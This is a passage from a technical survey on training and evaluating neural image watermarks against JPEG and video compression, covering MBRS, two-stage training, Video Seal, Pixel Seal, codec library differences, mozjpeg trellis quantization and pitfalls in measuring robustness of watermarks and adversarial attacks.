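
1. The embedder hides a random message in each picture.
2. The software picks real JPEG, JPEG-Mask or no damage at random and applies it to the marked pictures.
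3. The extractor reads the messages, and the software computes the loss. The message error has a weight of 10, the change to the picture 1, and the discriminator, a network that tries to spot marked pictures, 0.0001.
4. The optimizer updates both networks with whatever gradients reach them.

| Damage in the batch | What the extractor learns | What the embedder learns |
|---|---|---|
| Real JPEG | To read messages from real files | Only to keep the picture unchanged and fool the discriminator |
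| JPEG-Mask | To read messages from low frequencies | To hide messages in low frequencies |
| None | To read undamaged pictures | To hide messages that the current extractor can read |

Batches with real JPEG pull the embedder towards hiding nothing. Jia and colleagues argue that momentum counteracts this. Their optimizer, Adam, follows a running average of recent gradients. At its default setting, the average keeps 90% of its previous value at each step, so the message part of it falls to 90% of its earlier size after one batch of real JPEG and to 81% after two in a row. The embedder therefore keeps moving in the direction that the other batches set.

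MBRS embedded 64 bits in 128×128 images and had a bit error rate of 0.0092% after real JPEG at quality 50, or about one wrong bit in 11,000. The watermarked images had a PSNR of 36.49 dB. With 625 bits in 400×400 images, the error rate was 0.0012% and the PSNR was 39.32 dB.

Those rates are for models trained only for JPEG. When Jia and colleagues also trained for blur and cropping, the error at quality 50 rose to 4.14%, even though the watermark was more visible, at 33.5 dB. Making the watermark fainter also reduces accuracy. Weakening the JPEG-only model's watermark until the images reached 42 dB gave error rates of 1.35% at quality 50 and 33.17% at quality 10.

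A model trained on real JPEG at quality 10 had a lower error rate at that quality than one trained at quality 50 (14.55% against 26.32%), but a higher error rate at quality 50 (0.19% against 0.027%).

### What the simulated layer adds

Jia and colleagues also trained models without some of the three kinds of batch. The table gives error rates at quality 50, with most of the models adjusted to a PSNR of about 37.8 dB.

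| Batches used in training | Bit error rate |
|---|---|
| JPEG-Mask only | 35.65% |
| JPEG-Mask and undamaged | 36.18% |
| JPEG-Mask and real JPEG | 0.0991% |
| Real JPEG and undamaged | 0.0084% |
| All three | 0.0040% |

Training with real JPEG makes by far the largest difference. Without it, the networks overfit to JPEG-Mask, so the training loss becomes very low but the message still can't be read from real JPEG files.

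The model trained on real JPEG and undamaged pictures used no simulated JPEG. The message loss reached its embedder only from undamaged batches, yet the extractor misread just one bit in 12,000. This is probably because what the extractor learns from real JPEG files shapes the embedder's updates in the next undamaged batch. The effect resembles that of the whole-codec straight-through estimator (STE), except that the real damage and the slope of one occur in alternating batches instead of the same batch.

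Adding JPEG-Mask halved the error rate to one bit in 25,000. Jia and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance. Their results strongly support using real JPEG but only weakly support adding a simulation.

They also tried replacing JPEG-Mask with StegaStamp's formula, which they too attribute to Shin and Song. At quality 30, this lowered the error rate from 4.13% to 0.33%. At qualities 70 and 90, both versions had error rates below 0.003%. They kept JPEG-Mask because it did slightly better at 70 and 90 and because people rarely use qualities below 50.

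### Simulated JPEG in newer systems

Developers still use simulated damage in the style of HiDDeN. *ONRW* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2026) randomly applies simulated cropping, rotation, resizing, brightness changes and JPEG. It converts a picture into noise from which an image generator can recreate it, then adjusts the noise, instead of training an embedder, until a ready-made HiDDeN extractor can read the message after the damage. Because the extractor is fixed, it can't guide the optimization by adapting to JPEG, so the gradient of the simulated JPEG layer matters much as it does in an attack on a classifier.

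*ARIW-Framework* (Wu, Zeng and Lu, 2026) moves the noise layers inside the embedder. The embedder computes a separate change to the image for each type of distortion, then combines these changes using weights based on how well the extractor reads the message after that distortion. With 100 bits in 400 × 400 pixel images and a PSNR of about 42 dB, the extractor read at least 99.5% of the bits correctly after JPEG compression at quality 50.

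JPEG was still the hardest of the seven kinds of damage tested. With the watermark reduced to a fifth of its strength, accuracy fell to between 75% and 78% after JPEG but stayed above 89% for the other six.

Other developers have tried to make the simulation more accurate. *A Neural-Network-Based Watermarking Method Approximating JPEG Quantization* (2024) criticises HiDDeN's masks because they don't follow JPEG's quantization rule. It approximates the staircase-shaped rounding function with 500 very steep tanh functions and adds this approximation to ReDMark, which trains with uniform noise. The modified ReDMark had lower error rates after JPEG compression than the original, and its watermarks were less visible.

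The more realistic output probably helped more than the better gradient, because it let the extractor train on images closer to real JPEGs. The gradient is unlikely to be the reason because it can be very small. At quality 70, which the method used in training, a quantization table entry of 16 becomes 10, and a coefficient two levels away from a rounding threshold has a slope of only about 0.00001.

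### Freezing the embedder

Two-stage training, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, doesn't need a gradient through the codec. The developer first trains the embedder and extractor together on undamaged images, then freezes the embedder and trains only the extractor on damaged ones.

The second stage doesn't change the network that embeds the watermark, so the distortion can come from a real JPEG encoder, a video codec or a closed-source photo app. Developers don't have to build an approximation or check how closely it matches the real program. The watermarked images also stay the same, so further training can't make the watermark more visible.

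Jia and colleagues object that the embedder never learns how JPEG affects reading the message. They compare the method to a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step without considering later ones. An embedder trained without damage tends to hide the message where changes are hardest to see, and Bistroń and Piotrowski point out that JPEG discards this kind of faint, fine detail. The second training stage can help only where some trace of the message survives JPEG's rounding.

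Jia and colleagues tested the objection by training their own network in four ways, with watermarked images at a PSNR of about 40 dB. The table gives the bit error rates.

| Training method | Quality 90 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, with JPEG-Mask only | 36.08% | 38.83% | 38.11% |
| Two-stage | 14.20% | 27.21% | 33.72% |
| Two-stage, with JPEG-Mask in the first stage | 5.51% | 11.88% | 15.94% |
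| MBRS | 0.00% | 0.00063% | 0.081% |

Two-stage training did better than joint training with a poor approximation. But training the embedder with even a crude mask roughly halved the error, and training both networks together throughout almost eliminated it. Liu and colleagues had published a lower error rate for their own two-stage system, 22.3% at quality 50, with a more visible watermark (33.51 dB). That error rate is still far above the one for MBRS.

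### Practising on JPEG and getting worse

In September 2026, Bistroń and Piotrowski published a direct test of the second stage. They trained an embedder to hide 64 bits in 256 by 256 pixel images and an extractor to recover them, without applying any damage to the images. They then froze the embedder and continued training three copies of the extractor.

All three copies were trained on colour changes, blur and solarization, which inverts bright pixels. The control was trained only on these. The second copy was also trained on real H.264 compression, with constant rate factors from 16 to 23 (lower is milder), and the third on real JPEG compression at qualities from 75 to 95. The table gives bit error rates for the three copies and the original extractor.

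| Test | Original extractor | Colour, blur and solarization | The same plus H.264 | The same plus JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.288 | 0.329 | 0.372 | 0.395 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.392 | 0.429 | 0.463 | 0.472 |
| H.264, rate factor 16 | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.189 |
| H.264, rate factor 23 | 0.299 | 0.310 | 0.400 | 0.380 |
| Blur | 0.0164 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.405 | 0.075 | 0.480 | 0.447 |

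Training on compression made the extractor worse at reading compressed images, even at the settings used in training. The training procedure worked, since all three copies of the extractor, including the control, became much better at reading blurred images. The control also improved greatly on images with random black and white pixels, which it had not been trained on, but the two copies trained on compression lost that benefit.

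Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that the frozen embedder is the problem. It was trained without JPEG compression, so compressing the picture removes part of the message, which no extractor can then recover.

The original extractor read 71% of the bits after JPEG at quality 75, so the files still contained at least that much of the message. Missing information can therefore explain why the copies trained from this extractor failed to improve, but not why they got worse. Bistroń and Piotrowski suggest that the compressed pictures contributed gradients that were little more than noise.

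Competition between the kinds of damage could also have contributed to the higher error rates. The control was trained without a codec, yet its error rate at JPEG quality 75 rose from 0.288 to 0.329, almost two fifths of the rise for the copy trained on JPEG. For H.264 at rate factor 16, the fraction was about a quarter. The experiment didn't include a copy trained on JPEG alone, which would show how much harm comes from compression and how much from combining it with other damage.

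The rise at quality 75 is statistically clear across the 1,000 test pictures, with a 95% interval of 0.103 to 0.112. The interval accounts for variation between pictures but not between training runs, and all the copies used the same random seed. The experiment tested only one extractor architecture and one family of embedders, and Bistroń and Piotrowski describe their claim about other architectures as a prediction.

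Strengthening the watermark after training did not make up for training the embedder without JPEG. Multiplying the watermark's strength by 1.5 reduced picture quality by 3.5 dB and lowered the original extractor's error at JPEG quality 75 only from 0.288 to 0.246.

Bistroń and Piotrowski infer that the embedder must provide the robustness to compression, and that developers therefore need a differentiable model of the codec. The ablation by Jia and colleagues supports the first claim but not the second. Their embedder learned from undamaged batches to make watermarks that survive JPEG, without a differentiable version of JPEG, because the extractor was learning from real JPEG files at the same time.

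### Freezing the embedder after joint training

*Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024), a system from Meta, hides 96 bits in images or video frames. It first trains the embedder and extractor together on a wide range of distortions, then freezes the embedder and continues training the extractor. This second stage improved the results.

The joint stage includes real JPEG at qualities from 40 to 80 and real H.264 at rate factors from 9 to 27, along with cropping, rotation, blur and colour changes. To backpropagate through a codec, Fernandez and colleagues apply a straight-through estimator (STE) to the whole codec. They chose this over models trained to imitate the codec because it is easier to implement.

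Their loss has the same three kinds of terms as HiDDeN's. They rescale each term's gradient according to its size at the embedder's last layer, so that no term dominates just because its gradient is large.

Training on video codecs is slow, and video uses so much memory that batches must be small, which makes training unstable. Fernandez and colleagues therefore start with still images and add video later. In a test with 16-bit messages, this order worked best, and accuracy after strong compression rose quickly once training included video compression. Models trained on video from the start learned very little.

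To test the second stage, they trained the embedder and extractor of several models together for 1,000 epochs, then trained only the extractor for another 200. Average accuracy improved, as did accuracy after H.264 at rate factor 30 and after a combination of H.264, cropping and a brightness change. PSNR stayed the same because the second stage did not change the embedder.

Fernandez and colleagues trained Video Seal's embedder with compression before freezing it, while Bistroń and Piotrowski did not do so with theirs. This can't fully explain the different outcomes, because Fernandez and colleagues also tried leaving compression out until the embedder was frozen. They found no significant difference, although the results slightly favoured including compression from the start.

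Even in that version, the embedder had trained on other damage, such as blur and resizing. Both remove fine texture, as JPEG does, so training on them may have pushed the message into frequencies that also survive compression. *Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* similarly reports that training on some kinds of damage made watermarks more robust to related kinds that were absent from training. Bistroń and Piotrowski's embedder was trained without any damage. Their extractor and their arrangement of the message in the picture also differed, so this explanation still needs a test that changes only the embedder's earlier training.

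### Results of Video Seal's successors

Video Seal 1.0 increased the message from 96 to 256 bits. ChunkySeal, a scaled-up version, carries 1,024 bits, and according to Bistroń and Piotrowski its embedder is about ninety times larger. Pixel Seal, which Meta released in December 2025, carries 256 bits and still uses real JPEG with the whole-codec STE.

Pixel Seal's main changes concern the conflict between the loss terms. Souček and colleagues removed the squared change to the picture from the loss and rely on a discriminator to keep the watermark hidden. They train the model in three stages, none of which freezes the embedder:

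1. Both networks learn from the message loss alone, with a strong and clearly visible watermark.
2. The discriminator joins the training, and the watermark's strength gradually falls to a fifth of its initial value.
3. Both networks continue training at the final strength.

When Souček and colleagues used the final strength or the discriminator from the start, accuracy stayed at 50%. The same happened when they restored the squared-error term with a weight of 1. Training can therefore fail even with a usable gradient through JPEG if the other loss terms overwhelm the message loss.

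The table compares the average bit accuracy of Pixel Seal and earlier systems on AI-generated pictures and videos. The earlier systems include TrustMark, a jointly trained watermark with a 100-bit message. The combined test for pictures crops away half the area, changes the brightness and applies JPEG. The test for videos uses H.264 instead of JPEG.

| System | Bits | PSNR of pictures | Pictures, compression | Pictures, combined | Videos, compression | Videos, combined |
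|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS | 256 | 46.3 dB | 100% | 50% | – | – |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 43.3 dB | 100% | 54% | – | – |
| Video Seal, original | 96 | 53.7 dB | 93% | 74% | 86% | 70% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 48.7 dB | 95% | 69% | 89% | 63% |
| Pixel Seal | 256 | 48.9 dB | 98% | 91% | 86% | 70% |

The original Video Seal has the highest PSNR, but its watermark is more visible than that score suggests. Its changes are confined to small areas where they are easy to see, and PSNR averages them over the whole picture.

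Compression alone is no longer much of an obstacle for watermarks in still images. MBRS (2021) reads watermarks from compressed images at least as accurately as the newer systems. But it fails on cropped images, because its released version was trained with a crop that blacked out part of the image without moving the remaining pixels. Pixel Seal's advantage is that its watermarks survive cropping and compression together.

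Watermarks still have difficulty surviving video compression. Souček and colleagues write that Pixel Seal outperforms all related methods on video, but Video Seal 1.0 was more accurate after compression alone, with 89% versus 86% on one set of videos and 87% versus 86% on a set of real videos. Pixel Seal was trained only on still images, so its similar accuracy suggests that robustness to JPEG partly carries over to video codecs.

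An accuracy of 86% means about 36 wrong bits in a message of 256. That is too many to read an identification number without error correction, but it is enough to recognise a known message. If w of the n bits are wrong, the probability that a random message would match at least as well is

p = Σₖ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, for k = 0 to w

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. For Pixel Seal on the compressed AI-generated videos, the average of log₁₀ p was −48.6. A chance match that good is practically impossible, so the system can still show that a video carries a particular watermark even when it can't recover every bit.

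## When a robustness figure reflects the approximation

A published error rate for an attack or a watermark can depend more on the researchers' approximation of JPEG than on JPEG itself. Of the three plausible but mistaken inferences that lead to this, two make a system look more robust than it is, and the third makes it look less robust.

### "Gradient attacks fail, so the defence is robust"

The argument has three steps:

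1. An attacker who knew about the compression followed gradients in search of a harmful change.
2. If a harmful change existed within the permitted size, the gradients would have led to it.
3. The attacker found none, so the defence is robust.

The second step is the weak one because it depends on the gradient substitute, which is part of the attacker's software, not the defence. When Reich changed only the rounding function, accuracy under attack was 14.39% with the cubic approximation and 39.53% with the Fourier series. A defender who had tried only the Fourier series would have reported nearly three times the accuracy found with the cubic.

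Even 14.39% is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst permitted change, since someone may find a stronger attack. If even one altered picture fools the classifier after real compression, the classifier has a weakness, however crude the gradient used to make that picture. But a failed attack may only mean that the gradient was poor. Testing on real files doesn't rule this out, because Reich's weak attacks were also tested on real files.

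The early JPEG defences failed at the first step, since the attackers in their tests didn't know about the compression.

### "The watermark survives the simulated layer, so it survives JPEG"

When a watermark extractor reads the message after a simulated JPEG layer, the developer assumes that the layer removes everything JPEG would remove. That assumption fails if the layer is too mild or if its damage follows a regular pattern that real files lack. Uniform noise, for example, averages out over many blocks, while real rounding sets the same small coefficients to zero in every block.

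Training with the approximation makes this worse, because the networks learn to rely on signals that it preserves but real JPEG compression removes. The networks that Jia and colleagues trained only on JPEG-Mask still misread about a third of the bits in real JPEG files.

Testing through a differentiable approximation usually overestimates robustness, but it can underestimate the robustness of a watermark that wasn't trained with that approximation. For example, JPEG-Mask deletes strong high-frequency coefficients that a real encoder would keep, so a test that uses it could reject a watermark that survives real JPEG compression.

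### "The attack succeeds through the approximation, so it succeeds on real files"

A classifier that misclassifies the approximation's output may still classify the real codec's output correctly. The two images are very similar, but classifiers don't always give similar images the same label, which is why adversarial examples exist. Reich's most accurate approximation differs from OpenCV's output by about 1.7 levels in a typical pixel, which is more than an attack limited to 1 level can change any pixel.

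Many attacks that succeed through a differentiable approximation also succeed through the real transformation, because the perturbation is optimised to change the classifier's output and the approximation error is not. Attacks that only just succeed through the approximation, as Carlini–Wagner attacks tend to, are the most likely to fail through the real one. A success rate measured through the approximation therefore tends to overstate the attack's strength and understate the defence's robustness.

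### Two coefficients on either side of a threshold

Rounding thresholds are a hard case for any approximation. Suppose two blocks have lowest-frequency coefficients of 39.84 and 40.16, and the quantization table entry is 16. The blocks differ in brightness by only 0.04 levels, but their quotients, 2.49 and 2.51, round to 2 and 3. The table below compares these quotients with two that are equally close together but far from a threshold.

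| Quotients | True rounding returns | Difference | Cubic returns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 and 2.32 | 32 and 32 | 0 | 32.43 and 32.52 | 0.09 |
| 2.49 and 2.51 | 32 and 48 | 16 | 33.88 and 46.12 | 12.24 |

Near the rounding threshold, the cubic approximation gives about 2.12 and 2.88 before multiplication by the quantization step, while true rounding gives 2 and 3, so the approximation understates the real difference by almost a quarter. Far from the threshold, it produces a difference that the JPEG file doesn't contain. An extractor trained without other noise can learn to amplify even a difference of 0.09.

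A bit hidden in the pair near the threshold is often lost when the picture is saved, even though an invisible change there produces a difference of 16. The embedder outputs fractional pixel values, and saving rounds them. In a textured grey picture, rounding errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 shift each DCT coefficient by a random amount with a standard deviation of √(1/12), or about 0.29. Each coefficient in the pair is only 0.16 from the threshold, so about 29% of such coefficients end up on the wrong side. A simulation that skips the saving step would show no errors. An attack that pushes coefficients just past a threshold is fragile for the same reason.

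### Real encoders and decoders disagree

Real JPEG can give different results in different software libraries, because the standard leaves encoders and decoders some freedom. *Know Your Library* (Beneš, Hofer and Böhme, 2022) compared 13 versions of libjpeg, a long-established JPEG library, and one version of libjpeg-turbo, a faster offshoot of libjpeg 6b. The comparison used 1,000 colour photographs, mostly at quality 75 with the colour channels at half resolution.

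With default settings, the 14 programs produced three different results when compressing and three when decompressing. Changing how they compute the DCT raised the number of different decompression results to six. The table gives the PSNR between pictures from different decoders or settings.

| Comparison | Median PSNR |
|---|---|
| libjpeg 6b or libjpeg-turbo against versions 7 to 9 | 49.00 dB |
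| Versions 7 to 9 against 9a to 9e | 90.28 dB |
| Version 9e, default DCT against fast integer DCT | 46.13 dB |
| Version 9e, default DCT against floating-point DCT | 55.06 dB |
| Version 9e, quality 75 against quality 90 | 34.83 dB |

The largest difference between versions comes from how they resize the colour channels. libjpeg 6b enlarges them by interpolating between neighbouring pixels. From version 7 onwards, the library resizes them within the DCT, adding zeros for the missing high frequencies when it decompresses and dropping high frequencies when it compresses. All the versions gave identical results on greyscale pictures with the default DCT.

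The encoders differed less than the decoders. In the median picture, replacing version 6b with a version from 7 to 9d changed about 0.1% of the rounded coefficients, and replacing it with 9e changed about 0.5%. Raising the quality from 75 to 90 changed about 23%.

Naming a Python package isn't enough to identify the codec. Beneš and colleagues found that the imaging library PIL (now Pillow) uses different libjpeg versions on different systems, and that OpenCV's compressed output matched none of the versions they tested. Reich used OpenCV as the reference codec, so Reich's PSNR values measure closeness to OpenCV's implementation in particular. A perfect copy of libjpeg 6b's decoder would typically score only about 49 dB against version 7, and below 40 dB on about one picture in twenty.

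A difference of 49 dB between decoders is about as large as the change Pixel Seal makes when it adds a watermark, but it lies mainly in the colour channels, so switching decoders doesn't necessarily erase the watermark. Bistroń and Piotrowski put their watermark only in the brightness channel, partly because most distribution systems reduce colour resolution. Switching decoders could do more damage to attacks and watermarks that rely on fine colour patterns. Beneš and colleagues left the effect on watermarks to future work.

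Hardware can matter too. Libjpeg-turbo gave identical output on an AMD processor and an Apple M1, but Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, decoded each test file on both an x86 server and an Apple laptop and found that some watermark bits differed. Most of the files were videos. Both machines ran the same version of the conversion software, but it converted the decoded colours to RGB differently on each.

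### An encoder that doesn't round to the nearest integer

Mozilla's mozjpeg, which began as a copy of libjpeg-turbo in 2014, departs much further from the usual model. It makes files smaller with trellis quantization, which sometimes replaces the nearest integer with one that takes fewer bits to store. In simplified form, the encoder minimizes

cost = distortion + λ · bits

where λ sets how much distortion the encoder accepts to save a bit.

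JPEG stores a non-zero integer as a length followed by that many bits. The numbers 4 to 7 take three bits and 8 to 15 take four, so going from 8 to 7 saves a bit, but going from 7 to 6 saves nothing. *Increasing Trust in Image Analysis by Detecting Trellis Quantization in JPEG Images* (Hofer, 2024) describes how mozjpeg first rounds normally, then compares the result with smaller values that are the largest of their length, such as 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, and keeps the one with the lowest penalty. Because JPEG codes zeros in runs, the choices for successive coefficients depend on one another. The encoder therefore searches a trellis, which is a diagram of the possible choices, for the path with the lowest total penalty.

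Hofer uses the example of a coefficient of 540 with a table entry of 72. The quotient is 7.5, which ordinary rounding turns into 8. The decoder would return 576 for 8 and 504 for 7, so both are wrong by 36, but 7 takes fewer bits to encode, so trellis quantization would select it. If the file already contains 8 and someone compresses the decoded picture again with the same table, the coefficient is now 576. Choosing 7 would then add an error of 72, so the encoder is much less likely to change the value. Trellis quantization therefore has less effect on pictures that have already been through JPEG compression.

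A function that rounds each coefficient separately cannot reproduce mozjpeg's rounding, because the point at which mozjpeg switches from one integer to the next depends on the other coefficients in the block. If the quantization table entry is 16 and an attacker raises a quotient from 3.4 to 3.51, an ordinary encoder switches from 3 to 4, and the decoded coefficient rises from 48 to 64. Mozjpeg can keep the 3, which leaves the decoded coefficient at 48, because the error is only slightly larger (0.51 instead of 0.49) and 3 takes fewer bits to encode.

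Hofer compressed 10,000 photographs with mozjpeg and turned on its features one at a time. Trellis quantization changed more than 99% of the photographs. Excluding the lowest-frequency coefficients, the number it changed was 10% to 18% of the number of non-zero ones. With mozjpeg's default quantization tables, which differ from the standard ones, this ratio was 49% to 60% at every tested quality except 100.

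A third feature lets bright pixels near sharp edges exceed 255 before compression. The decoder clips them back to 255, which hides some of the ripples JPEG would otherwise leave. This feature changed 18% of the photographs but more than 92% of a set of text pages.

Such changes can mislead a neural network trained on files from a single encoder. Hofer trained three networks on libjpeg-turbo files, each to detect pictures with messages hidden by a different method. The table shows how often they flagged pictures without a message.

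| Hiding method the detector was trained on | False alarms, libjpeg-turbo | False alarms, mozjpeg |
|---|---|---|
| nsF5 | 1% | 99% |
| UERD | 4% | 43% |
| J-UNIWARD | 8% | 94% |

Both encoders used the same pictures and quantization tables, so Hofer attributes the difference to trellis quantization. These detectors rely on much fainter traces than a watermark extractor does, so an extractor may be less affected. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a network trained on one encoder will work with another.

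### The same quality number, different damage

Korus and Memon's simulated codec is the clearest case of a misleading quality setting. Its quality 50 matches about quality 80 in the standard codec, as measured by PSNR. With compression simulated at quality 50, training a camera's image processing together with a detector of manipulated photographs raised the detector's accuracy from about 45% to over 90%.

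At quality 80, the standard brightness entries of 16 and 99 become 6 and 40. The simulation labeled quality 50 therefore did about as much damage as a codec with steps roughly two and a half times finer than those of real quality 50. The gain over the baseline is still meaningful, since both were tested with the same compression, but an accuracy above 90% doesn't show how the system would perform at real quality 50.

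Relabelling the simulation as quality 80 wouldn't fully solve the problem, because equal PSNR doesn't mean the same information survives. Suppose the coefficient for the finest brightness texture is either 15 or −15. Real JPEG at quality 80 divides it by 40 and rounds the result to zero in both cases. The single sine wave at simulated quality 50 returns about 2.2 for 15 and −2.2 for −15. An extractor trained on the simulation could learn to read the sign, which the real file no longer contains.

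Quality numbers also differ between real programs. Beneš and colleagues point out that Adobe's software uses its own scale, and mozjpeg's default tables differ from the standard ones at the same nominal quality.

Even with the same encoder and setting, JPEG can damage watermarks much more in small pictures than in large ones. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 watermarks after JPEG at quality 50. The average bit error rate was 0.20 on pictures of 299 by 299 pixels and 0.07 on pictures of about 2,040 by 1,300. Most watermarks work internally at a fixed size of 224 to 512 pixels. The extractor shrinks a large picture before reading it, which averages away much of the fine damage from compression. A small picture may need enlarging instead, which does not average the damage away.

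### Checks that expose each error

The most basic check is to save the altered picture with whole-number pixels, compress it with a real encoder and measure the result on the decoded file. This catches watermarks that survive only a simulated layer and attacks that succeed only through an approximation. Kazempourradi and colleagues apply the same principle to image fingerprints, short codes that identify a picture. They build attacks using differentiable copies of the fingerprinting methods, but count an attack as successful only if the original method also fails on the 8-bit picture.

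Testing with several encoders shows whether a result depends on one library's arithmetic. A sensible minimum, based on the evidence from Beneš and colleagues and from Hofer, would be libjpeg-turbo, a recent libjpeg and mozjpeg with its default settings. Testing at quality settings that the attack or training didn't use shows whether the method was fitted to a single quality, which is a separate problem.

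Neither check helps if an attack fails because its gradient is poor. In that case, the tester should try several backward passes, such as the identity, the cubic's slope and an average over qualities, and report the strongest attack for each picture. Gradient-free attacks are also useful. They change the picture by a finite amount, run the complete system and keep changes that help. They need no surrogate, because a finite change can cross a rounding threshold that a derivative doesn't capture. However, they need many trials, because a picture has so many values to adjust.

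Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if an attack without access to gradients beats one with access, or if a single-step attack beats a multi-step one. An attacker with more information or more steps should do at least as well, so either result suggests that the gradients are misleading. If all the attacks fail, the defence may be robust, but their failure doesn't prove it.

### A protocol that measures the damage

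Bistroń and Piotrowski designed a test protocol around two further checks, which are how much damage each distortion does and whether the watermarking model was trained on it. The protocol has 32 tests, each with a fixed setting instead of a random range, including JPEG at qualities 90, 75, 50, 30 and 10, H.264 at rate factors 23 and 30, and H.265 at 28. All the compression comes from real encoders. For JPEG, the protocol specifies only "an image library", so the differences between libraries could still affect the results.

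For every test, they report the bit error rate and the PSNR between the watermarked picture and its damaged version. The PSNR would show if a nominal JPEG "quality 50" behaved like quality 80. It also shows when a setting is weaker than it sounds. When they blurred pictures with a filter 3 pixels wide, raising the nominal blur strength from 1.0 to 2.5 lowered the PSNR only from 30.13 to 28.98 dB, because such a small filter cuts off most of the extra blur. With a filter 9 pixels wide, the PSNR fell from 28.64 to 24.27 dB.

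Measured damage is useful for comparing versions of the same distortion, but not for comparing different kinds. Halving the brightness and cropping a picture to half its area gave almost the same PSNR, 12.24 and 12.22 dB, but the error rates for a 64-bit watermark were 0.0001 and 0.4931. Cropping moves the message away from where the extractor expects it, and PSNR doesn't measure this shift.

The protocol also sorts tests by whether training included the distortion at settings that cover the test, included it only at other settings, or did not include it at all. Researchers often count the second case as a new distortion, which makes a watermark seem to generalize better than it does. For example, Bistroń and Piotrowski trained an extractor on JPEG at qualities from 75 to 95. A test at quality 75 is within the training range, a test at quality 50 uses the same distortion at a new setting,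 and a test with random black and white pixels uses a new distortion.

The tests used 1,000 pictures from the COCO dataset and 100 from BSDS300. Error rates on the two sets differed by an average of only 0.0046, so the choice of pictures had little effect. But all the pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of picture size that WARP measured.

### The JPEG test in WARP

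WARP, from September 2026, is a much larger comparison, with 32 watermarks and 34 kinds of attack. Abud and colleagues built it on WIBE, an earlier test framework from the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS). In ISP RAS's *Source code for wibench.attacks.distortions*, the JPEG test converts the watermarked image to 8 bits per channel, saves it as a JPEG with Pillow and reopens it. The default quality is 50, and all other settings are Pillow's defaults.

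The test therefore uses a real codec and rounds pixel values, without the simulated layers used in training. For MBRS, for example, ISP RAS's *Source code for wibench.algorithms.mbrs.wrapper* runs only the trained embedder and extractor. But the JPEG test uses only one encoder, and its exact behaviour can depend on which libjpeg version Pillow uses on each machine. Recording that version with the results would make them easier to reproduce, and adding mozjpeg would test a different way of choosing coefficients.

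WARP uses the weights that each watermark's developers released, so the watermarks it tests on JPEG differ in their training. Video Seal's training included real JPEG at the tested quality, while older methods based on fixed transforms had no training at all. A low error rate at quality 50 helps someone choose a watermark for ordinary JPEG files, but it is weaker evidence that the watermark will survive compression that wasn't used in its training.

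The rankings are more stable than the error rates. Averaged over 39 attack settings, the ranking of the 24 watermarks hardly changed across five sets of pictures, with rank correlations above 0.88 against the COCO ranking. The average error rate fell from 0.208 on the smallest pictures to 0.147 on the largest. Abud and colleagues recommend reporting picture size alongside robustness.
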